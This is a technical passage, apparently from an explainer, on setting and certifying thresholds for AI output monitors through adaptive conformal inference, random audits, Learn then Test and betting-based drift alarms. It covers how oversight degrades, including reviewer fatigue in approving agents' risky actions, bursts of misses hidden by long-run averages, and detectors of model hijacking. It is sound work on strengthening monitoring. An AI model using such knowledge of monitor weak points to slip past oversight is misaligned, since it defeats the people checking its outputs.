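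El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse ACI with a fixed delay and a verdict on every case. With a delay of ten steps, their rule is equivalent to ten separate ACI sequences, each handling every tenth case. If the rule were used for flagging with γ = 0.005 and starting thresholds of 0.5, each sequence could allow 101 extra misses, or 1,010 in total. A single shared threshold with up to nine pending misses would allow only 110.

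Their simulations suggest that the effect of a delay depends on how long past errors help predict new ones. With independent errors, delays of up to 40 steps made no difference. When errors were correlated over time, large step sizes worked best if the delay was much shorter than the time the correlation took to fade, and small step sizes worked best once the delay was about as long as that. A company whose system has faults in short bursts may therefore gain little from reacting strongly to verdicts that arrive after the burst is over.

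### When more flags make reviewers less accurate

A lower threshold sends more outputs to reviewers, who may then make more mistakes. In the running example, 1,200 faults reach customers when reviewers wrongly approve a tenth of the flagged faults. If a lower threshold flags 2,500 faults but the extra work makes reviewers approve 30% of them, 500 unflagged faults and 750 wrongly approved ones reach customers, or 1,250 in total. The recorded miss rate would fall by half even though 50 more faults reached customers.

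If the same people do the audits, their tiredness also raises e. They record fewer misses, so the threshold rises and the true miss rate settles higher.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a human reviewer who must approve software agents' riskier actions. The reviewer made no mistakes in the first C reviews and then became less reliable by two percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With C = 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw all 125 actions, but only 42% did when the reviewer saw 64% of them. This result follows from the assumed decline in reliability, which the study did not test on people.

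The evidence on human error is less direct. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling radiologists' reading rate raises the risk of omission errors by 25%. If the same increase applied to auditors with e = 30%, e would rise to 37.5% and the true miss rate from 1.43% to 1.6%. However, *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* found no significant difference in correction rates between day shifts, when radiologists handled 26 reports an hour, and night shifts, when they handled 20.

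In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. This pattern suggests that the reviewers became less careful, but Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, so the agents' code may have improved instead.

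A company can prevent flagged outputs from overloading its auditors by having separate staff review them. The auditors' workload then depends on the audit rate and the number of released outputs, so lowering the threshold slightly reduces their workload because fewer outputs are released.

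## What can go wrong while the long-run average is on target?

Random flagging can keep misses at 1% of outputs even if the detector contributes nothing. Suppose that 5% of outputs are faulty and the software flags 80% of outputs at random. One fault in five gets through, so misses make up 1% of outputs. Out of 100,000 outputs, reviewers receive 80,000 and customers receive 20,000. Those 20,000 contain 1,000 faults, so customers see the same 5% fault rate as they would with no check.

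### Ruling out useless compliance

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) discusses the related objection that ACI may meet its target only by reacting to past mistakes, with a threshold that swings between too strict and too lenient and never settles near the right value.

Researchers therefore often add a limit on regret, measured in quantile loss. For flagging, the loss of a threshold τ is α(1 − τ) on every output, plus τ − s_t if the output is faulty and its score s_t is below τ. This leaves out a term that is the same for every threshold. Suppose that every faulty output scores 0.9 and every sound one scores below 0.5. The best fixed threshold is 0.9, with a total loss of 100 over 100,000 outputs. Random flagging amounts to using a threshold of 0 for 80% of outputs and 1 for the rest, which gives a loss of 900. Its regret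 is 800 over this run and grows in proportion to the length of the run.

*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same reasoning to exclude methods that alternate between empty and full prediction sets. It bounds ACI's regret at order 1/γ + γT. This bound grows more slowly than T if γ is close to 1/√T, but it exceeds T for steps above 1, where the coverage bound is tightest. Requiring a regret bound that grows more slowly than T therefore excludes the huge steps that reduce ACI to counting outputs.

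Quantile loss is only a rough substitute for the number of flags. On a sound output, a threshold of 0.3 has the same loss whether or not the system flags it.

Low regret does not guarantee coverage either. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, prove that it does for independent draws from a fixed source, if the scores are spread smoothly and the method ignores the features of the current case. Without those conditions, a method can have no regret and no coverage. In their example, the true scores alternate between 0.5 and 1, and the method's cut-offs alternate between 0.4 and 0.9. Every prediction set misses by 0.1, but the method has no regret because the best fixed cut-off for a 50% target is off by 0.25 each time.

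The same thing can happen in flagging with a 1% target. Suppose every output is faulty, the suspicion scores alternate between 0.5 and 0, and the thresholds alternate between 0.501 and 0.001. The system misses every fault, with an average loss of about 0.0085. The best fixed threshold, 0, misses nothing but has a higher loss of 0.01.

Swap regret, a stricter measure, closes this gap. It compares the method's loss with the loss it would have had if it had replaced one value with another every time it used it. In the first example, replacing each 0.4 with 0.5 would lower the loss, so the method has high swap regret. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that, for smoothly spread scores, low swap regret is equivalent to correct coverage among the cases that share each cut-off. This equivalence helps little with flagging, because every sound output has a conformal score of 0. When 97% of scores share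 one value, their theorem allows a coverage error of at least 48 percentage points.

Another approach limits interval length directly. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) compares a method's intervals with the shortest fixed interval that would have covered enough points in hindsight. On exchangeable data, an algorithm can match that length with a coverage shortfall of order √(log T/T). On arbitrary data, keeping every interval within μ times that length can raise the number of errors to order log(1/w)/log μ times the target, where w is the smallest length that matters. For w = 0.001 and μ = 5, this factor is about 4.3, ignoring constants. The paper also proves that no single algorithm achieves the best trade-off for both kinds of data.

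### Misses that come in bursts

A limit on the average allows misses to cluster, even if the limit applies after every output. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) studies a rule under which the number of errors up to any time t may not exceed αt. With a 1% target, the system would have to flag the first 99 outputs. Even a method that knows the data source exactly needs larger prediction sets to obey this rule. If the expected increase in set size must stay low throughout a run of T outputs, the smallest achievable total increase is of order T^(1/3). Liu notes that the rule does not control errors over a moving window. For example, after 50,000 outputs without a miss, the next 505 could all be misses.

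Sparse audits make bursts of misses longer. Suppose a software update raises the miss rate from 1% to 10%, and the threshold has to fall to bring the rate back down. If people audit 1% of outputs, the first audited miss comes after an average of 1,000 outputs, about 100 of them misses. In one case in twenty, it takes about 3,000 outputs or more.

With a drop of g = 0.05 per audited miss, γ is 0.0005, and the threshold falls by an average of 0.0005 × (0.10 − 0.01) = 0.000045 per output. It therefore takes about 6,700 outputs to fall by 0.3. If the miss rate stays at 10% until then, the system misses about 670 faults, two thirds of the allowance for the whole run. The system can still finish on target if it misses no more than 330 faults in the other 93,300 outputs.

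In practice, the miss rate would decline as the threshold fell, so the adjustment would take longer, but the number of misses above the allowance would be about the same. That number averages 0.3/γ, or 600, by the telescoping sum. The table shows how this number depends on the audit rate and the size of the drop.

| Share of outputs checked | Drop per observed miss | Step size γ | Misses above the allowance | Outputs needed at a 10% miss rate |
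|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 6 | 67 |
| 100% | 0.005 | 0.005 | 60 | 670 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.003 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 600 | 6,700 |
| 1% | 0.016 | 0.00016 | 1,900 | 21,000 |

*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) notes that small steps adapt slowly after a large change, while large steps are unstable. If each audited miss lowered the threshold by 0.3, a single one would almost correct it, but every audited miss during normal operation would also lower it by that amount.

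Capping the threshold at 1 gives little protection here. With 1% audits and g = 0.05, the cap limits expected misses in any stretch of L outputs to αL + 2,100. The 2,100 alone is twice the allowance for the whole run.

### Steps that shrink

Shrinking the step over time stops the threshold from swinging on stable data, but it also slows the threshold's response to later changes. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the steps never increase and scores lie between 0 and 1, average coverage on any sequence is within (1 + γ_1)/(γ_T T) of its target. With steps of t^(−0.6), the step after 100,000 cases is 0.001 and the bound is 2 percentage points, compared with about 0.2 points for a constant step of 0.005. With these shrinking steps, however, the threshold converges to the ideal one if the cases are independent draws from a fixed source.

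In tests on Australian electricity demand and 45,000 shuffled photographs, with a 10% error target, long-run coverage looked the same for these shrinking steps and a constant step of 0.05. The estimated chance of covering the next case stayed close to 90% with the shrinking steps but fluctuated widely with the constant step.

Over moving windows of 1,000 cases, however, the constant step looked steadier. After several errors in a row, its sets became so wide that they were certain to cover the true answer, which evened out the average. A smooth moving average of misses is therefore weak evidence that a threshold is well chosen.

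Gui and colleagues show that their method of overriding split conformal prediction combines the two guarantees better than shrinking the steps does. On stable data with fairly evenly spread scores, the summed gap between the chance of a miss and the target grows as √T with their method, compared with T^0.7 with steps of t^(−0.6).

With sparse audits, the step has to shrink as audits accumulate. Suppose the drop per audited miss starts at 1 and shrinks as n^(−0.6), where n is the expected number of audits so far. After 1,000 audits it is about 0.016, as in the last row of the table. A change at that point would cause about 1,900 misses above the allowance, more than three times as many as with a constant drop of 0.05. The worst-case slack for the first 100,000 outputs would be about 13 percentage points.

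The company could return to a larger step after a change. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the long-run guarantee still holds with such resets, as long as they are rare and the steps do not become too small. But the company first has to detect the change from the same few audits.

### Several step sizes at once

In dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference (DtACI), Gibbs and Candès avoid choosing one step size by running eight copies of ACI, with steps from 0.001 to 0.128.

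1. It multiplies each copy's weight by exp(−η × loss), where the loss is the copy's quantile loss and η sets how fast the weights react.
2. It replaces a small share of each weight with an equal share of the total, so that no copy's weight falls to zero.
3. It updates each copy's working level using the error that the copy itself would have made.
4. It picks a copy at random according to the weights, or uses the weighted average of their levels.

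For any interval of L steps, with L chosen in advance, the bound limits the average excess loss to roughly √(log L/L) + √(V/L), where V is the total amount the ideal level moves during the interval. Turning this into a bound on local coverage requires smoothness assumptions about the scores.

In simulations where the source changed gently, then sharply, then gently again, DtACI adjusted its step size to each phase. An older method, which weighted past cases about equally, was slow to increase its step size and never reduced it afterward. The older method did slightly better on stable data.

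DtACI adapts better to local changes, but its guarantee on the long-run average is weaker. Its long-run error rate converges to the target if two tuning parameters, η and the share in step 2, shrink to zero. Gibbs and Candès recommend constant or slowly varying values because shrinking ones make the method less responsive. They found only a small bias in their tests, but with their constant settings and eight step sizes, their theorem's bound on the bias exceeds 100 percentage points.

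DtACI also needs more verdicts than ACI does. A copy with a higher threshold might have released an output that the system flagged, so DtACI needs a verdict on whether that output was faulty. In the running example, reviewers of flagged outputs could supply those verdicts, and the company could weight the verdicts from audits by 1/p_t. But the researchers tuned the method for intervals of 500 steps, and 500 outputs contain only about five audits. Collecting 500 audits takes 50,000 outputs, half the run, and yields about five misses when the system is on target, which is very little evidence for choosing among eight step sizes.

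### Limits on every window

Bhatnagar and colleagues wanted low regret on windows of every length. Their method, strongly adaptive online conformal prediction (SAOCP), starts a new copy of an adaptive rule at every step. Most copies run briefly, but a few run for a long time. The prediction is a weighted average of the active copies, so a recent copy can receive most of the weight after a change. For scores between 0 and 1, they prove that regret on every window of k steps is at most 15√(k(ln T + 1)).

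This limit is too loose for a 1% target. Over 100,000 outputs it is about 16,800, while flagging everything gives a quantile loss of at most 1,000, so a system that flags every output would also satisfy it. The limit also applies to quantile loss rather than to the number of misses. Coverage on every window requires further assumptions about how the scores are distributed and how fast their source changes.

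In tests, the method did much better than these bounds suggest. The tests used 4,227 daily time series and a 10% error target. With one forecasting model, the largest coverage error over any 20 consecutive steps averaged 61 percentage points for split conformal prediction, 40 for an earlier version of DtACI and 17 for SAOCP. Much of the improvement came from adjusting the cut-off directly. When the earlier version of DtACI did the same, its error fell to 21 points.

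All these tests provided the true answer for every case. With 1% of outputs audited, a copy that lasts for 1,000 outputs has about a 10% chance of an audited miss when the system is on target. During a burst with a 10% miss rate, there is still a 37% chance that 1,000 outputs pass without an audited miss. No combination of step sizes can correct for misses that the audits don't catch.

### Groups with many misses

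An average over all outputs can also hide a language, customer or topic with many misses. Suppose the assistant works in 20 languages, with 5,000 outputs in each. All 1,000 allowed misses could occur in one language, which would have a 20% miss rate while the overall rate stayed at 1%.

The simplest remedy is to set a separate threshold for each language. If every output is checked and γ = 0.005, each threshold allows up to 101 extra misses, so the limit for each language is about 3%. With 1,000 random audits, each language gets only about 50. For g = 0.05 and a starting threshold of 0.5, the slack per language is then 0.55/(0.05 × 50), or 22 percentage points.

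Fifty audits per language can reveal only large differences in miss rate. They would find about ten misses in a language with a 20% miss rate, but at a 5% rate there is about an 8% chance that they would find none. If all 20 languages were exactly on target, about 12 would show no misses, while one or two would show at least two, an apparent miss rate of 4% or more. It would take about 8,000 audits in total to tell 1% from 2% in every language at the two standard deviations used earlier.

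Groups often overlap, since one output can belong to a language, a customer and a topic. Ramalingam and colleagues extend ACI to overlapping groups by giving each group its own adjustable number. The cut-off for an output is the sum of its groups' numbers, and an error on that output raises each of them. At the end of a run, the coverage error in group i is at most the largest absolute value among all the groups' numbers, divided by γT_i, where T_i is the number of outputs in group i.

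They prove that the numbers grow at most in proportion to √T. For 20 groups of 5,000 outputs and γ = 0.005, the limit is about 130 percentage points, which any method would satisfy. The numbers stayed much smaller in their experiments, and they conjecture that a stronger bound holds when each case is either fully in or fully outside a group. Their proof also relies on the empty prediction set, which flagging lacks.

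Another option is to set the cut-off from past scores, giving more weight to cases that resemble the current one. *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) does this and adjusts the working level as ACI does. This avoids sharp boundaries between groups, but it still needs labelled cases near the current one, and ten audited misses are too few to estimate how the right threshold varies across languages. The method also clips its working level between 0 and 1, which can break the pathwise bound unless a level of 0 returns every possible answer.

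### Faults among released outputs

If the miss rate is exactly α and the system flags any outputs, the fault rate among released outputs exceeds α. In the opening example, that fault rate is 5%.

Coverage can be much worse among selected cases than among all cases. *CAP* (Bao, Huo and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that first select cases and then issue prediction sets only for those. Its goal is selection-conditional coverage, meaning that a selected case's set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α. In one simulated run with a target miss rate of 10%, ordinary conformal prediction left out the true answer in 20.95% of selected cases.

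CAP (calibration after adaptive pick) calibrates each selected case using only comparable past cases. Past cases may have helped to shape today's selection rule, so applying that rule to them is not always enough to identify the comparable ones. For rules based on an average or quantile of past scores, CAP therefore swaps each past case with the current one and keeps the past case only if it would still have been selected. This makes the two cases exchangeable given their selection, so the ranking argument of split conformal prediction applies again. In the simulated run, CAP's error rate was 7.62%. An older method that lowers the error target for each interval had an error rate of 1.59%, but its intervals were excessively wide.

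In *Online Selective Conformal Prediction*, Sale and Ramdas (2025) found that many existing ways of choosing calibration cases fail to give selection-conditional coverage. Their own method gives this coverage but requires a stronger form of symmetry, and Bao and colleagues show that it never keeps more calibration cases than CAP does.

CAP's exact guarantee does not cover selection by an ACI threshold, because that threshold depends on past verdicts. The guarantee requires independent draws from a fixed source and a selection rule that depends either on past selections alone or on past scores but not their order. For changing data and arbitrary selection rules, Bao and colleagues combine CAP with DtACI and prove that the expected error share among selected cases converges to the target if the tuning parameters shrink to zero and the number of selections keeps growing. That result requires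 a verdict after every selection.

A company could use CAP as a second check on outputs that pass a first filter. If audits are random, the audited cases could serve as the calibration set, but a 1% target requires at least 99 of them. At a 1% audit rate, collecting that many takes about 9,900 outputs that pass the filter, and more if CAP discards some of the audited cases. Bao and colleagues report that their rule for selections based on past decisions sometimes keeps so few cases that the prediction interval becomes infinite, which in flagging means withholding the output.

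Even then, the guarantee would apply to outputs that passed the first filter, not to those that customers receive. Suppose 95,000 outputs pass and the second check limits misses to 1% of them, or 950. If it flags half of the 95,000, the remaining 47,500 could contain all 950 misses, a fault rate of 2%.

The fault rate that customers see is easier to measure than to guarantee, because a random audit of released outputs estimates it directly. In the opening example, auditing 1,000 of the 20,000 released outputs would find about 50 faults, compared with about ten if only 1% of released outputs were faulty.

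## What stronger guarantees hold if the stream does not change?

ACI limits the average miss rate over a run, but not the miss rate of the threshold in use at any moment. If outputs keep coming from the same source, a company can certify that a particular threshold misses at most 1% of outputs.

### Calibrating once

The company draws n outputs at random, without regard to their suspicion scores, and people check all of them. For each candidate threshold τ, it then calculates R̂(τ), the share of the n outputs that τ would have missed. Conformal risk control picks the largest τ for which

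(n·R̂(τ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With n = 500 and α = 1%, this allows four misses, since 5/501 is just under 1% and 6/501 is over 1%. With fewer than 99 labelled outputs, the company must again flag everything.

For plain misses, the rule gives the same threshold as split conformal prediction, and the same ranking argument proves the guarantee. The "+1" counts the next output as a miss in advance. The rule also works for losses between 0 and 1, such as the severity of a fault.

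This guarantee holds on average over calibration samples, and for many samples the true error rate exceeds the target. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) gives an example with 500 calibration cases and a 10% target, where the true error rate is above 10% for 48% of samples.

Learn then Test limits the share of bad samples to a chosen δ. For a threshold with k misses among n outputs, it calculates the probability of k or fewer misses if the true miss rate were exactly α. The threshold passes if this probability is at most δ. The company tests thresholds in an order fixed beforehand, from lowest to highest, and stops at the first failure. It can therefore certify an unsafe threshold only if the lowest unsafe one passes. The probability of that is at most δ, so testing many thresholds requires no further correction.

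| Labelled outputs | Misses allowed by conformal risk control | Misses allowed by Learn then Test, δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | Nothing passes |
| 299 | 2 | 0 |
| 500 | 4 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 83 |

In the running example, about 30 of 1,000 random outputs are faulty. Conformal risk control would let nine of these through, while Learn then Test would let only four through. The Learn then Test threshold therefore has to catch about 87% of faults, which requires flagging more outputs.

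Both methods need verdicts on outputs above and below the current threshold. Audits of released outputs can support lowering it but not raising it, because they don't show which flagged outputs would become misses at a higher threshold.

### Tests on language-model monitors

Schirmer and colleagues compared conformal risk control with another high-probability method, which requires an upper confidence limit on the error rate to meet the target. They used both mainly to control the false-alarm rate, the share of safe outputs that the monitor flags. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much weaker Mistral 7B solved math problems, and a scoring model rated each step. Both methods kept the false-alarm rate within their guarantees and raised correct alarms about halfway through a solution, earlier than two monitors built on sequential tests. Calibrating for missed detections instead also kept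 their rate on target, but strict targets led to many false alarms.

They also tried a signal that needs no separate scoring model: Mistral's own confidence in each word. At a false-alarm target of about 30%, the monitor caught around half of the wrong solutions with this signal, compared with over 90% with the scoring model.

*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly what happens without a statistical margin. Its monitor uses a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, and it passes some inputs to a larger model. The monitor had to classify at least 80% of inputs correctly, with 90% confidence, while calling the larger model as rarely as possible. The researchers used 500 random splits of the data to compare Learn then Test with a selector that accepted any setting whose observed error was at most 20%.

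| | Learn then Test | Observed error only |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that returned a setting | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Trials that broke the 20% error limit | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| Average share of inputs sent to the larger model | 45.2% | 20.8% |
| Average accuracy | 82.3% | 80.3% |

The last two rows cover only trials that returned a setting. The untested selector fails so often because it tends to pick settings that barely meet the limit in the calibration data, and their true error is about as likely to be above the limit as below it.

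In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested scores that vendors present as probabilities. Their tasks included blocking harmful prompts, detecting attempts to hijack a model and filtering search results. They controlled faults per released output, which Learn then Test can handle because it tests each threshold separately. They combined 47 model-dataset pairs with six error limits from 5% to 50%, giving 282 settings.

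| Rule for choosing the threshold | Settings with a measurable error rate | Exceeded the limit | Average excess, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the score as a probability | 250 | 42.0% | 7.09 |
| Use the observed error rate | 209 | 51.7% | 1.17 |
| Learn then Test, δ = 10% | 153 | 7.8% | 0.10 |

Learn then Test returned no threshold in 129 settings, which were probably the harder ones, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But the gap remains when all 282 settings are counted, with 37%, 38% and 4% exceeding the limit. In one of the worst cases, with a 15% limit, 60.9% of the prompts that the first rule released were unsafe. That rule could also be too strict. With the model Jev on another dataset, it released 69% of harmless prompts, while Learn then Test released 97% and still met the limit.

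At the strictest limit, 5%, Learn then Test returned a threshold for only ten of the 47 pairs. A 1% limit would be harder to meet, because at the same confidence level it requires at least 230 released calibration cases with no faults.

None of these three studies tested a threshold on a stream that had changed since calibration. Pona and colleagues came closest by training the small classifier on synthetic conversations and testing it on four other datasets, but they calibrated on a random half of the test data. This shows that calibration can make up for a detector trained on different material, as long as the verdicts come from the stream where the system will run.

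Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tested one kind of change in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*. A language model judged whether answers were correct, searched the web when it was unsure, and abstained if it remained unsure. The researchers repeated the searches about three months later. Many of the pages had changed, but with the old thresholds the error rate among accepted judgments stayed below every target. At a 20% target, it went from 16% to 15% on one dataset and stayed at 18% on the other. But the questions and answers were the same, so the test gives little evidence about what happens when users start asking different questions. The proof covers only a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, while the main procedure searches many pairs. A stricter variant corrects for the search.

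A fixed threshold cannot respond to a larger change. If faults became twice as common, the miss rate would double and stay there until the company recalibrated.

### Certifying thresholds while auditing

A company may have no labelled outputs when it launches a system. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, therefore start with the safest setting, which here means flagging every output, and raise the threshold as auditors' verdicts arrive. The auditors need to check only some of the outputs.

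For each candidate threshold τ, the software keeps an imaginary stake that starts at 1. It bets that τ misses less than α of outputs. After output t, it multiplies the stake by

1 + λ_t(α − m_t(τ)A_t/p_t).

Here m_t(τ) is 1 if output t is faulty and scores below τ. A_t and p_t are defined as before, except that audits now include flagged outputs. The bet size λ_t may depend on earlier results, and must lie between 0 and 1/(1/p_min − α) so that the stake cannot become negative. The stake falls sharply after an audited miss and grows slightly after any other output.

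If the true miss rate of τ is α or more, the weighted term averages at least α, so the stake cannot grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. For example, with δ = 0.05, a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game and cannot go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever holding $20.

The software raises the threshold to τ once the stakes for τ and all lower candidates have each reached 20. The system can use an unsafe threshold only if the stake for the lowest unsafe candidate reaches 20. So with at least 95% probability, every threshold the system ever uses has a true miss rate of at most α. The company can look at the results after every verdict without weakening this guarantee.

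With an audit rate of 1% and a target of 1%, the largest allowed bet is about 0.01, so each output without an audited miss multiplies the stake by about 1.0001. If the auditors find no misses, the stake reaches 20 after about 30,000 outputs, or 300 audits. Learn then Test needs 299 audits to reach the same conclusion, so being able to check continually requires almost no extra audits in this case.

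With the largest bet, however, a single audited miss permanently reduces the stake to 0. A bet half that size leaves half the stake after a miss, but the stake takes twice as long to reach 20 if there are no misses. If τ's true miss rate is μ, the stake grows fastest when the bet is about 1 − μ/α of the maximum. The table shows roughly how long certification takes with that bet.

| True miss rate of the threshold | Best bet, share of maximum | Outputs needed | Audits needed |
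|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 30,000 | 300 |
| 0.2% | 80% | 63,000 | 630 |
| 0.5% | 50% | 195,000 | 1,950 |
| 0.8% | 20% | 1,390,000 | 13,900 |

With the running example's 1,000 audits, the company could typically certify only thresholds that miss faults in at most about 0.33% of outputs. A threshold at that limit catches about eight in nine faults, while one exactly on target catches two in three. The company also has to learn the right bet size from its own results. Xu and colleagues show that standard online learning methods can eventually match the best fixed bet on a simplified measure of growth.

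### Fewer audits for the same certificate

Xu and colleagues find that, for a given audit budget, the best probability of auditing an output is proportional to the standard deviation of its loss, given the information available to the software about that output. When misses are rare, this standard deviation is close to the square root of the chance of a miss. Auditing in proportion to that square root also makes ACI's estimates most precise.

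They also use a predictor r̂, an estimate of the chance that the output is a miss at threshold τ. The model under calibration can supply it. The weighted miss in the bet becomes

r̂ + (m_t(τ) − r̂)A_t/p_t.

This has the right average no matter how poor the predictor is, because the audits correct its errors. A poor predictor only makes the stake grow more slowly.

A predictor reduces the variance only slightly when misses are rare. In the earlier example, 10% of outputs have a miss rate of 8% and the rest have 0.2%. With uniform 1% audits, a predictor that gave each output its group's exact miss rate would reduce the variance by only about 6.5%, because it could not distinguish the faulty outputs within each group. A predictor that could do so would be more useful for flagging those outputs.

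Xu and colleagues compared four labelling policies on simulated data and ImageNet, using a 10% error target, 95% confidence and a budget for labelling 30% of cases. The policies were: label everything, label a random 30%, follow a pretrained model's uncertainty, or adjust that model with the labels collected so far. For the same number of labels, both model-based policies reached less cautious settings than the other two. On ImageNet, the adjusted model did about as well as the pretrained one. All four policies used an unsafe setting in fewer than 5% of trials.

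The researchers reshuffled ImageNet for each trial, so the source never changed. Errors were also common. At the 10% target, labelling randomly chosen cases would find one error in about 33, while the company finds one miss in 10,000 outputs.

Hultberg and colleagues replace the stakes with a formula. At each sample size n, the company picks the largest threshold whose observed miss rate is at most α minus a safety margin, and the guarantee covers all sample sizes at once. At a 1% target and 95% confidence, the margin is at least as large as the target until n reaches 718. The method allows no misses in 1,000 labelled outputs and 63 in 10,000. Learn then Test allows 83 in 10,000 if the sample size is fixed in advance.

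The advantage is that the company can calculate in advance how fast the margin shrinks. It shrinks in proportion to √(log log n/n), and Hultberg and colleagues prove that no faster rate works for all sample sizes. If the margin is designed for one sample size, the true error rate will repeatedly exceed the target as data accumulate. Their version requires a verdict on every calibration case, so it does not include a labelling policy.

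They also allow a change in the source if the company knows exactly how much more or less likely each kind of case has become. A company might know this when it plans to double the share of requests in one language and expects nothing else to change, but it won't know this for a new kind of fault.

### Raising an alarm when the stream changes

The same kind of evidence can show that a certificate no longer holds. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, compare a model's error rate in use with its error rate on earlier test data. They raise an alarm when a lower confidence limit on the error rate in use exceeds an upper confidence limit on the test error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, however often the company checks. In their simulation, an ordinary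 test with a 10% false-alarm rate soon exceeded that rate when it was repeated as data arrived.

Harmless changes do not trigger the alarm. One test applied blurring, zigzag lines and a shift in position to images of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only the shift consistently triggered the alarm, although it looks the least damaging to a person. A second test added fog to photographs and tracked the coverage of prediction sets. Only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently triggered the alarm at a 5-point tolerance.

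When the source drifts, their method tracks the average error rate since the start, so a long period with few errors can hide a recent increase. If the miss rate were 0.5% for 50,000 outputs and then jumped to 2%, the average would not pass 1% for another 25,000 outputs.

A company can watch for a recent rise in the miss rate by reversing the bet. It multiplies a stake by 1 + λ(m_tA_t/p_t − α), with λ at most 1/α, and raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20. If every output's chance of being a miss, given the past, is at most α, Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm to 5%. If the company audits 1% of outputs and uses the best bet size, it needs on average at least 7,400 outputs, or 74 audits, to detect a miss rate of 5%, and at least 78,000 outputs to detect a rate of 2%.

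These figures assume the change comes at the start. If it comes after a long safe period, the stake has shrunk and needs time to recover. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard remedy, which is to start a new test at every step and raise the alarm when any test succeeds. The average time to a false alarm is then at least 1/δ steps. To limit false alarms to about one in 100,000 outputs, the company would need a stake of 100,000 instead of 20, and detecting a 5% miss rate would take at least 28,000 outputs.

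### Adding machine-made labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, try to shorten the delay with labels from another model. At each step they collect one human label and 15 machine labels. Their estimate of the current error rate has two parts:

η × (error rate according to the machine labels) + (human result − η × machine result on the same case).

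The second part removes the machine's bias on average, so the limit on false alarms holds even if the machine is wrong. The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the machine, and the software adjusts η using only past data.

They tested the method on a small question-answering language model and introduced harder questions at step 200. The model's average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The alarm came at around step 530 with human labels alone, about step 500 with machine labels added, and about step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the labeller and an adjustable η. This last alarm's delay after step 280 was roughly a third shorter than with human labels alone. They allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would make all these alarms later.

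When misses are rare, the benefit of machine labels depends heavily on the machine's false alarm rate. Suppose that 1% of outputs are misses and the machine correctly labels 80% of them. If it wrongly labels 1% of the other outputs as misses, unlimited machine labels would reduce the variance of the estimate by about 35%, as if the company had done about 50% more audits. If it wrongly labels 5%, the reduction is only about 10%. A company that could afford to run the more accurate machine on every output would gain more by using it to flag outputs before release.

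### Running ACI and a certificate together

The table compares the guarantees for a 1% target. The certificates are for 95% confidence.

| Method | Assumption about the stream | Guarantee | Minimum number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACI with random audits | None, if nobody can predict the audits | Expected miss rate over the run is at most 1% plus a slack | None, but the slack is 1.1 points after 1,000 audits with g = 0.05 |
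| Conformal risk control | Exchangeable outputs | The next output's chance of being a miss is at most 1%, averaged over calibration samples | 99 |
| Learn then Test | Independent outputs from a fixed source | The chosen threshold's miss rate is at most 1% | 299 |
| Betting with weighted audits | Independent outputs from a fixed source | Every threshold ever used has a miss rate of at most 1% | About 300 |

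A company can have both kinds of guarantee by using the highest certified threshold as ACI's cap instead of 1. ACI's limit on the expected miss rate still holds, even if the certificate is wrong. While the source stays the same, every threshold at or below the cap also meets the certified miss rate. The lower cap limits how far ACI's threshold can drift upwards during quiet periods.

The same audits can serve both ACI and the betting process. ACI uses audits of released outputs, and the betting process also requires verdicts on flagged outputs to certify a higher threshold. If reviewers check every flagged output, their verdicts have a weight of 1. If the system withholds flagged outputs without review, people have to audit a random share of them.

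This requires flagging more outputs, because 1,000 audits are enough to certify only a threshold that misses far less than 1%. The cap would be 0 until the first certificate, so the system would flag at least the first 30,000 outputs. The company can avoid this by checking a random sample of outputs before launch and using Learn then Test to set the first cap.

The reversed bet runs at the same time, using the audits of released outputs. After an alarm, the company discards the certificate and the verdicts it was based on, returns the cap to 1 and starts certifying again. Until a new certificate is ready, the company has only ACI's guarantee, unless it is willing to flag everything.

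ACI is also needed until the alarm goes off. If the miss rate rose to 2%, the alarm would take at least 78,000 outputs on average to go off, while ACI would first lower its threshold after about 5,000 outputs, when an auditor found the first miss.
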